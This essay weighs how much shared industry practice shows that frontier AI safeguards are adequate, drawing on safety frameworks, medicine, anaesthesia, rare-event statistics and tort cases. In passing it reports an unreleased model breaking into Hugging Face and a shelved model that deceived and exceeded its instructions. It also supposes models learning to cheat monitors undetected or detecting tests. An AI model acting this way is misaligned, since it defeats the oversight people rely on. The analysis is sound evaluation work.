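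| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed | Depends on evidence about every such competitor |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No promise to delay |

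"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automating AI research, which Williams and Freund call a very high bar. Even above that bar, neither of the two promises to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the new policy. If Anthropic had five competitors in such a race, and each independently had a 90% chance of being able to make the required argument, the chance that all five could make it would be only 59%. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that is a much weaker commitment.

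Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively. They thought that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took those risks seriously. They became more positive on closer reading, partly because Anthropic had kept its existing protections and would publish more about its risks. They had also doubted that the company would ever have paused, and thought it better to be honest about that than to keep a promise it would not follow. They still wanted more unilateral commitments, and noted that Anthropic largely judges its own progress.

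Their account includes another of Anthropic's justifications, that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any developer with a similar policy has the same incentive. If four such developers report that their models are below a threshold, each has given the answer that avoids those consequences. Weakening the consequences makes such a report more believable, but it also means that less happens when a model does reach the threshold.

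At least one developer has reported a result that would cost it money. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, says that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. This is better evidence than a report that a model fell short of the threshold, because OpenAI had an interest in not paying for those safeguards. But it also had reasons to make the declaration. It was already under scrutiny because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the declaration advertised Astra's capabilities.

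### Policies that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework also has a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

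Google DeepMind's clause is broader than OpenAI's. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, notes that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It presents these safeguards as recommendations to the industry, and adds that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. A competitor's release can trigger OpenAI's clause, and OpenAI would have to announce the change, but Google DeepMind's wording sets neither condition.

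METR counts all three companies among the nine that have conditions for halting deployment. A reviewer who treated their conditions as three separate judgments about when to stop would overlook how much each depends on the other two.

Suppose five developers all think their current safeguard is too weak, but each would adopt a stronger one only if the other four did. All five will keep the weak one. If they had started with the strong one, the same policies might have kept them there. Matching safeguards therefore don't show whether any of the developers considers the safeguard adequate, because their agreement partly reflects how the firms respond to each other.

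Comparisons with competitors can also make a large risk seem small. Suppose five models would each help an attacker equally well. If one developer withdrew its model, the attacker would use another. Every developer can then truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk, even if the five together create far more risk than anyone should accept. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. When it plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its policy requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

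There is still a good case for conditional commitments. A careful developer that stopped alone could leave development to careless ones, and a promise to match competitors gives those competitors a reason to improve. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a similar argument from OpenAI, which wants shared rules so that each company can slow down knowing what the others have to do. Anthropic's new format also helps reviewers, because the company publishes what it thinks the industry needs alongside what it will do alone. This makes it harder to cite Anthropic's practice as proof that the practice is enough.

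If rivalry is what keeps developers from doing more on safety, they should support rules that bind everyone, and several say they do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers and government measures to change their incentives. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked for an antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match a commitment Anthropic had made on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

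Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, reject the companies' explanation and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Vanderpool (2026) reports that customers sued four developers on 18 September, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could keep such an agreement, because technology executives compete so fiercely.

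Support for common rules fits the rivalry explanation but doesn't prove it, because established companies may also gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. The reviewer can look at what the proposed rules would do. The carmakers' agreements limited how much any of them would protect the public. By contrast, an agreement on minimum safeguards that any developer could exceed and outsiders could check might make everyone safer, but the reviewer should count the companies' endorsements of those safeguards as one joint decision.

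### What a costly act reveals

A careless company can publish the same safety framework as a careful one, because neither gives up much by publishing it. But a company that cared only about revenue would usually release a finished product, so a decision to hold one back is better evidence of what the company believes.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI's confirmation was a response to a Wall Street Journal report on the decision earlier that day.

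OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that its safety tests can stop a release, but several things weaken that evidence. OpenAI still had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers might also have disliked a model that deceived them and exceeded its instructions, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold it back. And the news came at a time of public pressure over safety, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The evidence would be stronger if a company withheld a model its customers would have loved, without public attention.

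OpenAI had made other sacrifices that summer. It paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold, according to Axios. Its new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Both measures followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so they are weaker evidence of what the company would have done without it.

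The shelved model also affects how much a reviewer should infer from OpenAI's releases. If a company's tests never stop anything, passing them is no evidence of safety. Suppose the tests stop half of all unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. A safe model is then 1.9 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5). To raise that ratio to 10, the tests would have to stop about nine in ten unsafe models. One cancelled release can't establish that rate, so the reviewer should ask each developer for a full list of the models it tested, delayed or abandoned, and have outsiders retest some of those that passed.

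## Check whether a bad practice would have been found out

Firms may have copied a practice from one another, and all of them may profit from it, yet their continued use of it can still be good evidence that it works. That depends on whether they would have dropped it if it didn't. Let d be the probability that the firms would by now have discovered and dropped the practice if it were inadequate, and assume that they would certainly have kept an adequate one. If they all still use it, the likelihood ratio in favor of its being adequate is

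$$\frac{1}{1-d}$$

The ratio is 10 if d is 90%, but only 1.1 if d is 10%. The formula does not depend on where the practice came from, so a shared template does not limit how strong this kind of evidence can be, though it does limit the strength of endorsements.

Firms discover that a practice is bad only if it fails, somebody notices the failure, somebody traces it to the practice, and the news reaches the people who chose it. If each of these four steps has a 97% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of discovery, d, is 89% and the ratio is 8.7. At 80% for each step, d falls to 41% and the ratio to 1.7. A single unlikely step can make the record nearly worthless as evidence. A bakery learns within hours that a new oven burns the bread, but the cancers that asbestos causes appear decades after exposure.

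### Experience with and without feedback

Psychologists have studied the same problem in individual experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts with excellent intuitions, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

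They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units have both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does. People who pick individual stocks or make long-term political forecasts don't have both, however experienced they are.

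A person can be an expert at one task and not at a closely related one. Weather forecasters predict ordinary temperature and rainfall better than they predict hail. An AI developer's safety staff may likewise be very good at recognising attempted fraud, which they see constantly, but have no comparable skill at recognising the early stages of a biological attack. They may not notice the difference, since Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and redundant, as it is when five firms have all seen the same reassuring test result.

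People learn the wrong lesson from feedback in some environments, which the psychologist Robin Hogarth called "wicked". Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A developer that retrains a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could be misled in a similar way. If the model learned to cheat without being detected instead of not to cheat, the number of alarms would fall and the developer would think the training had worked.

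Clear feedback also doesn't help if people ignore it. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each candidate. The formula above assumes that firms drop a practice once they know it is bad, so a reviewer should look for a case where they did.

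Kahneman and Klein were writing about individuals' intuitions, and a company can use measurements instead. But somebody still has to judge which measurements to rely on, and if no safeguard has ever visibly failed, nobody has had much practice at making that judgment.

### Established treatments that failed when tested

Medicine gives a rough idea of how often a common practice turns out not to work. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40.2%) found the practice no better than a lesser therapy, which the paper calls a reversal. Another 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. Slightly more than half of the practices with a clear result therefore failed.

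This doesn't mean that 40% of medicine is useless. Steven Novella, a neurologist writing for Science-Based Medicine, points out that researchers are probably more likely to test controversial treatments than well-established ones. The journal may also have preferred to publish surprising results.

Other samples give lower figures. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 1,644 trials of established practices, or 24%, after leaving out reversals that a later review of the evidence contradicted. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 such trials in leading cancer journals, or 13%. All these samples have some version of Novella's problem, because somebody had to think each practice worth testing.

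Doctors can agree on a useless treatment while watching it fail. In one reversal that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe, national guidelines had recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those assigned stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of the others, and 5% had adverse events such as skin damage, compared with 1%. Doctors must have seen many clots in patients who wore the stockings, but they could not trace these failures to the practice because they could not tell from their own patients that the rate would have been about the same without it.

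A reviewer can't apply any of these percentages to AI. But new safeguards are more like contested treatments than like setting a broken leg, so a starting probability above 90% would be hard to defend for a safeguard that nobody has tested. The medical trials also require less than adequacy, since a treatment passes if it beats a lesser one.

### Rare accidents in anaesthesia

Anaesthesia is a closer parallel to safeguards against catastrophe, because its worst accidents are rare. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice insurance payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). In response, a committee chaired by John Eichhorn studied past claims and concluded that more careful monitoring would have prevented many of the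 accidents.

The committee's standards took effect in mid-1985 and were published in 1986. The main requirements were that an anaesthetist be present throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987, *From the Literature*). The department had expected resistance to mandatory standards but met none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986).

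In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards, and nearly every anaesthetist in the country came to follow them. That agreement had shared causes. Eichhorn was secretary of the national committee, which used Harvard's standards as a template. Anaesthetists who deliberately departed from the standards and injured a patient could also expect to lose the lawsuit, so they had a reason to comply whether or not the monitoring worked. But Eichhorn recalls that many anaesthetists, perhaps most, had already adopted versions of several measures on their own.

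So the case for the standards depends on what happened to patients. Islam and Auerbach reviewed the evidence in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* and found that the society had acted on only speculative evidence of benefit. Eichhorn had since identified 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia among more than a million cases at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988, only one of which came after the standards took effect.

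The drop was not statistically significant. The standards were in force for roughly the last quarter of the period. If they had made no difference and the number of operations had been steady, there would still have been about a one in five chance that at most one of the 11 accidents happened in that quarter.

Eichhorn cites a later review with more patients, in which catastrophic accidents fell more than fivefold. He relies most on insurance premiums, which fell by 66% for the anaesthesia faculty at Harvard between 1986 and 1991. He argues that insurers would not have cut premiums without a financial reason. This is better evidence than the anaesthetists' agreement, because an insurer that underestimates accidents loses money. But premiums would also have fallen if other changes had reduced accidents, and Islam and Auerbach note that some experts give as much credit to better training and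 safer drugs as to the standards.

### What a trial of 20,802 patients could detect

The pulse oximeter, a device that shines light through the skin to measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying, was just coming into wide use in 1986. The first national standards only encouraged it, and the society made it compulsory in 1989. No one had run a randomized trial of the standards as a whole, but researchers in Denmark then ran one of the oximeter. They randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not, and published the results in 1993.

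The oximeter clearly helped staff detect low blood oxygen. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reports that staff detected it in 7.9% of the patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of those without. They also gave the monitored patients more oxygen. During surgery, 12 monitored patients showed signs of too little blood reaching the heart muscle, compared with 26 of the others. But the two groups did not differ significantly in complications after surgery (10% with an oximeter, 9.4% without) or in deaths (1.1% and 1.0%).

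Pedersen and colleagues calculate that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%. The trial is therefore good evidence that oximeters do not prevent as many as a sixth of all complications in well-run hospitals.

The trial provides almost no evidence about the accidents that had worried Harvard. At the rate Eichhorn found, 20,802 patients would have about 0.2 such accidents, so the most likely result was none in either group, even if oximeters prevented every one. The researchers would have needed about 900,000 patients without oximeters to expect ten accidents among them. The trial recorded seven deaths that anaesthesia might have caused, three with an oximeter and four without, which is far too few to compare. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* also finds that no randomised trial of oximetry has been large enough to detect an effect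 on deaths around the time of surgery.

The anaesthetists in the Danish trial were more impressed by oximeters than the results warranted. Eighty percent felt more secure using one, and 18% thought one had helped them avoid a serious event. They may have been right, but an anaesthetist who responds to an alarm never learns whether the patient would have recovered anyway, so whenever the patient does well, the alarm seems to have prevented a serious event.

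Oximeters are cheap and nearly harmless, and they detect a condition that can kill. That would be enough to justify using them even if only half of all anaesthetists did. Nobody has measured how much they reduce the risk of a disaster, and probably nobody will now. Pedersen and colleagues note that many anaesthetists refuse to work without one, which makes another large trial unlikely. When everybody adopts a practice, there is no comparison group, so universal agreement can prevent researchers from collecting the evidence that would have justified the practice.

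### How little silence proves

Frontier developers have never caused a catastrophe, and someone defending their common safeguards may cite that record. A short calculation shows how much it is worth. If the probability of a catastrophe is p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

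$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If twelve companies operate for three years without a catastrophe, they have 36 company-years between them, and the upper bound on the risk is about 8% per company per year. The risk may be lower, but the record alone can't rule out a rate that high. Lowering the bound to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or 250 years for twelve companies.

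Suppose the yearly risk of an incident is 0.1% per company with an adequate safeguard and 1% with an inadequate one. The chance of 36 company-years without an incident is then 96% if the safeguard is adequate and 70% if it is inadequate, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. That record would raise the probability that the safeguard is adequate from 30% to 37%. A single endorsement in the earlier example was stronger evidence, with a ratio of 2.25.

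Even these figures are too optimistic, because they treat the company-years as independent. If every developer uses the same filter, a method that defeats it at one company may defeat it at all of them. In the extreme case, where the companies all fail or survive together in any given year, there have been three trials instead of 36, and the upper bound is 63% a year. (This uses the exact formula, because 3/n is a poor approximation when n is small.) The earlier years may not count at all, because a model tests the safeguards against weapon-building only if it could help someone build a weapon. If only the latest year's models could, there are just 12 company-years and the upper bound is 22% a year.

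The oil industry had a much longer record. In 2010 people cited offshore drilling's past safety as the reason everyone had trusted blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well that goes out of control. Only a well that goes out of control tests its preventer in an emergency, and crews needed the device to stop a blowout far less often than they drilled wells. After ten emergencies without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 26%.

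The same goes for a filter against biological weapons. A developer may report that billions of conversations have passed without a disaster, but n is the number of serious attempts by people who could have succeeded with the model's help, and that number might be zero.

### The feedback frontier developers get

Developers get good feedback on common misuse. People try every day to get models to write scams or produce forbidden images, and those who succeed often post the method online. Suppose a developer faces 1,000 such attempts a day and wants its filter to let through no more than one in 1,000. A filter ten times worse would let through about 70 a week instead of 7, and a team that checks a sample of conversations should soon notice the difference. If several developers have kept the same filter for a year under these conditions, their agreement is some evidence that the filter is adequate.

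Developers hear about filters that are too strict more reliably than about filters that are too loose. A customer will complain to the company when the filter blocks a harmless request, but the victim of a scam usually has no idea which model wrote it. Developers may therefore loosen a filter further than they would if they heard from both.

For more dangerous misuse, most of what developers know comes from their own testers and monitors. This feedback is partial because it mostly covers the failures that testers can find. Even a test that finds no failures is less reassuring if the model could detect that it was being tested.

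When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, all four steps happened, and OpenAI changed its practices in response. But the victim was another company, with its own systems and its own reasons to investigate. A reviewer can't assume that failures inside a developer would be discovered as easily.

Developers get almost no feedback on whether a safeguard would prevent a catastrophe, so a useless safeguard could have the same record as an excellent one until an attack succeeds. A novice who got real help with a weapon from a model would not report it, and investigators might never connect an attack to a particular model. If an attack did succeed, developers would learn that the safeguard was inadequate only after people had been harmed.

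### What incident reporting has produced so far

Reporting laws could make failures more visible. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay.

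Neither California's law nor the EU's required anyone to publish a count of incidents by the end of 2026. California's first summary is due from January 2027, and the EU's reporting duty does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives. A defender of a common safeguard therefore can't treat a lack of published reports as evidence of few incidents.

California's summary will be of limited help to a reviewer. Its information will be anonymised and aggregated, so unless it also describes which safeguards failed, other developers won't be able to trace an incident to a practice they share. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It mainly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that physically hurt nobody might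 not qualify.

A reviewer with access to the firms can ask for more than the law requires, starting with a list of each firm's failures and what it changed after each one. An empty list may mean that the firm had no failures or that it has no way of noticing them. The firm with the longest list may be the one looking hardest for failures.

### Near misses and stress tests

When disasters are too rare to learn from, firms can study near misses, which happen more often. Robinson described an alarm at OpenAI that took two and a half hours to produce a response. That delay is evidence of how well the monitoring system works, even though nothing terrible followed. Several such delays at different companies would be a reason to doubt a monitoring practice they all share.

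Near misses are hard to convert into a probability of catastrophe. If developers had five a year and one in 100 would become a catastrophe, the risk would be about 5% a year, but the one in 100 can only be a guess until a catastrophe has happened. Near misses and catastrophes may also have different causes. Experience with ordinary oil spills, for instance, did not prepare American responders for an uncontrolled well. Engineers can also disagree about whether a near miss shows that a safeguard worked or that it nearly failed.

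In a stress test, testers deliberately try to make the safeguard fail, and the rule of 3/n applies to their attempts. If a government sets a limit of one success per 10,000 serious attempts, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that a filter meets it. A developer can automate that many, but automated attempts tend to be variations on a few ideas. If the 30,000 attempts amount to 50 distinct methods, and all the variations on a method succeed or fail together, the upper bound on the success rate is about 6%, or 600 times the limit. Real attackers may also use methods that no tester thought of. Testers from competing developers could add some variety.

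A team can look for untried methods by running what Klein calls a premortem. Its members imagine that the plan has already ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because doubts tend to go unspoken once an organisation has committed to a plan. A premortem yields ideas for tests, so the reviewer should ask which of them the firm tried.

A developer could also test the feedback itself by staging incidents without warning its monitoring staff, for example by having a colleague imitate a model that is trying to copy its own weights. It would then record how many incidents reach the executives who approved the safeguard. If all of 30 staged incidents reach them, the upper bound on the share that go missing is still about 10%. But the test would give a measured figure for two of the four steps, noticing a failure and reporting it, and most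 claims about common practice include no such figure.

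## Decide what weight to give common practice, with the law as a guide

After an accident, companies often defend themselves by showing that they took the same precautions as others in their industry. Courts have been deciding how much weight to give this evidence for more than a century, and a reviewer can learn from their decisions.

In a negligence case, though, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, which is slightly different from the reviewer's question of whether the safeguard is adequate. On the economic version of the court's test, a careful firm takes every precaution that costs less than the accident losses it would prevent. A developer could therefore pass by using the best filter anyone knows of, even if that filter is not adequate. Civil courts also usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of a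 shared cause, five endorsements made it 58% likely that a safeguard was adequate. That would be enough for a civil court, but few people would accept a 42% chance that a safeguard against mass murder is inadequate.

### Four possible rules

Common practice could settle the matter, create a presumption, count as one piece of evidence, or serve only as a floor.

If common practice settles the matter, a firm that did what its industry does has done enough. American courts traditionally judged doctors this way, as a dissenting judge explained in the Supreme Court of Washington's *Gates v. Jensen* (1979). The rule suits medicine because jurors know little about it, and because doctors can find out in advance what the law expects of them. But it also lets an industry set its own standard. The carmakers who agreed not to clean exhaust better than the law required could have cited their agreement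 as proof that they had done enough.

Under a presumption, which is weaker, the firm that followed common practice wins unless someone shows that the practice was not good enough. The legal scholar Solomon (not the philosopher Miriam Solomon) proposes presumptive rules that defer to custom, statutes and the market. These rules would spare courts from working out the right precautions in every case, while still letting them correct a bad custom. But the challenger has to produce evidence that the firm usually holds. An outsider who suspects that a filter is weak, for example, may have no access to the test results. A reviewer could reduce this problem by granting the presumption only to firms that open their records.

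In a 1903 case against a railway, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do, but that the standard is reasonable prudence. Treating common practice as one piece of evidence fits the likelihood ratio well, since its weight can vary from case to case. It also makes verdicts hard to predict, because two juries could hear about the same custom and reach opposite conclusions.

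When common practice is only a floor, matching competitors does not show that a firm's precautions are adequate. A firm that does less than its competitors still needs a good reason, because a precaution that several rivals use is probably affordable. However, a strict floor could force a firm to copy a useless precaution or give up a better alternative. It also gives the industry a reason to keep common practice weak, because each firm that improves raises the floor for everyone.

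### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that stretch of coast, in fair weather around midnight on 8 March. A gale caught them the next day near Atlantic City, when turning back would have been at least as dangerous as going on. The last barge in each tow leaked, its pumps failed, and it sank on 10 March after the crew had escaped.

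Four other tugs with similar tows had set out on the same afternoon and sheltered behind the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The government broadcast forecasts from Arlington twice a day, and the one on the evening of 8 March predicted winds "becoming fresh to strong". The radios on the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* belonged to the captains, and neither worked properly. The captain of the *Montrose*, whose radio was home-made, said that he would certainly have sheltered if he had heard the reports.

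The owners of the barges and the coal sued. Judge Coxe tried the case, *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, and held that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply working receivers. He also found the barges unfit for sea, so their owner had to share the loss. The tugs' owner appealed, and Judge Learned Hand upheld the decision for the Second Circuit in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which became the most famous American opinion on industry custom.

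Hand considered whether it was a complete defense that the industry had not yet generally adopted receivers. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence. But a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts have to decide what care requires. Some precautions are so important, he wrote, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A receiver was cheap and, if maintained, fairly reliable, and it warned of dangers that a tug's crew could not learn about any other way. A tug pulling heavy barges strung out over half a mile could not easily reach safety once a storm arrived.

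Hand also relied on what the other captains had done, remarking that courts seldom have such evidence of what impartial experts think. He acknowledged that these experts were not fully independent. Two of the captains who testified had been influenced by seeing other tugs turn in, but each had also heard a forecast himself, so their decisions were more than imitation.

### What the custom was

The two judges disagreed about how common radios were on other tugs. Coxe cited a captain's testimony that 90% of coastal tugs had radios, and found that using them was almost universal. Hand wrote that only one company equipped its tugs with radios and that there was "no custom at all".

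Coxe and Hand could both have been right about the facts, because Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, whoever owned it, while Hand asked which owners supplied one. A reviewer of AI companies could face the same problem if engineers at five developers run a certain test on their own initiative but only one developer requires it. Whether the test is common would then depend on whether the reviewer counts the developers where it is run or the developers that require it. The test may also disappear at the other four when those engineers leave.

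By Coxe's count, the tugs' owner had fallen below common practice, so a court could hold it liable without criticising the industry. Hand counted practice as divided, and wrote that in such a case the court need not hesitate, because those who thought the device necessary were right and the others were "too slack". Neither count required a court to overrule a practice that everyone followed, so the case is weaker support for doing so than Hand's words suggest.

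*Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) describes how critics of Hand's opinion went back to the trial record. The economist William Landes and the judge Richard Posner concluded that Hand was wrong on the facts and that at least 90% of tugs on the East Coast had radios. The law professor Richard Epstein reached the same conclusion in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) and called the opinion "a populist manifesto". Landes and Posner also observed that later courts citing the case have generally not followed Hand in rejecting the custom defence outright.

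### A test that eye doctors did not give

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington rejected a practice that a whole profession followed. Barbara Helling had seen the same two eye doctors since 1959, and between 1963 and September 1968 she consulted them nine times. They attributed her problems to her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision. The doctor thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or longer.

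Experts for both sides testified that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that young had glaucoma. A jury found for the doctors. The Supreme Court of Washington reversed and held that the doctors had been negligent as a matter of law, so a new jury would decide only the damages. The court cited Holmes and Hand, and reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and that a young patient deserved the same protection as an older one.

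Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about the reasoning. The doctors had taken all the precautions their profession commonly prescribed, and he found it illogical for judges without medical training to call them careless. He thought the court was imposing something close to strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even without fault. In his view, Helling should not have to bear a loss that a simple test could have prevented. He was separating who should pay from who acted badly, and a reviewer of safeguards does not need to decide either question.

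State legislators reacted within a year. According to a committee report, their original bill would have restored the old standard, under which doctors had to show the skill and care "practiced" by others in their profession. The version passed in 1975 instead referred to the skill "possessed" by others. In *Gates v. Jensen*, another glaucoma case, the majority relied on that change to keep the *Helling* rule, because a doctor can possess the skill to give a test without giving it. Two judges dissented, arguing that the legislators had plainly meant to overturn the rule. In *Harris v. Groth*, a later case summarised by LexPlug, the court held that the legislature had adopted *Helling*'s standard of reasonable prudence in another statute.

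The pressure test was also a less reliable way to detect the disease than the court implied. According to *New perspectives on glaucoma screening* (1981), only about one in ten people with raised eye pressure has glaucoma, and pressure tests are justified for screening only when combined with visual field tests. Suppose a test cost $5 and wrongly flagged 1% of healthy young patients. Doctors would have to test 25,000 people to find one case, at a cost of $125,000, and about 250 healthy people would need further tests. That might still be worth paying to save someone's sight, but the court made no such calculation.

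The court in the tug case had better grounds for criticising an industry than the court in *Helling*. Other captains had used the forecasts that night and avoided the storm. In *Helling*, no expert described doctors who routinely tested young patients, so the judges had little more than their own reasoning to set against the profession's. A reviewer who wants to reject a common safeguard should look for a firm that already does better, or for test results that show a stronger safeguard would work.

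### When customers can bargain

Landes and Posner also objected to Hand on theoretical grounds. Suppose a radio costs a tug owner $50 a trip and prevents $500 of expected losses to the customer. An owner who installs one can raise the price of a tow by $100, and the customer is still $400 better off. Competitors then have to install radios too or lose business. Landes and Posner reasoned that a device worth much more to customers than it costs should already be customary. The owner of the lost barges had hired the tugs, so on this view Hand chose an unsuitable case for rejecting custom.

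The argument does not work for strangers. The owner of a boat moored along a canal has no dealings with the companies whose barges pass, and cannot pay them to use better ropes. If a barge breaks loose and hits the boat, the barge company bears the cost only if the law makes it pay. Epstein makes the same distinction between strangers and people who deal with a firm, and Posner later applied it as a judge.

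In the Seventh Circuit's *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated* (1993), a barge had drifted away from a dock near Chicago and done about $100,000 of damage to another dock and two boats. Custom required the barge's owner to tie it up securely and the dock's operator to inspect the ropes from time to time, but nobody had inspected them for almost five days. Judge Posner wrote that the industry's precautions might be too weak to protect the owners of the boats, because the industry could ignore some of the harm it did to them. But the barge owner and the dock operator did business with each other, and the only remaining dispute was how to divide the bill between them. He told the trial judge to settle that dispute by concentrating on whether each had followed the custom, without a full analysis of costs and benefits.

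Hemel's reply to Landes and Posner is that customers and firms may not know that a precaution is worth its cost. He imagines a radio that costs 7 and a tug that would otherwise face expected losses of 10. The radio will reduce those losses by either 9 or 1, with equal probability, and the owner can pay 2 to find out which. The owner has three options:

- Do nothing, at an expected cost of 10.
- Install the radio without investigating, at a cost of 7 plus average remaining losses of 5, or 12.
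- Investigate, and install the radio only if it works well. This costs 2 for the research, plus an even chance of either 8 (the radio and the remaining losses) or 10 (no radio), for a total of 11.

Doing nothing is cheapest, so a sensible owner doesn't find out whether radios work. If 100 owners each have one tug, the answer would save them an average of 1 each, or 100 in total, for research that costs 2. No owner wants to pay for it because the others could use the answer for free. The custom of going without a radio can therefore persist even if radios work well and every customer can bargain. Hemel argues that lawsuits help to get the research done, since someone who might win 1,000 in damages has a good reason to spend 2 on an expert. He concedes that most cases settle before judgment and that courts sometimes get the answer wrong.

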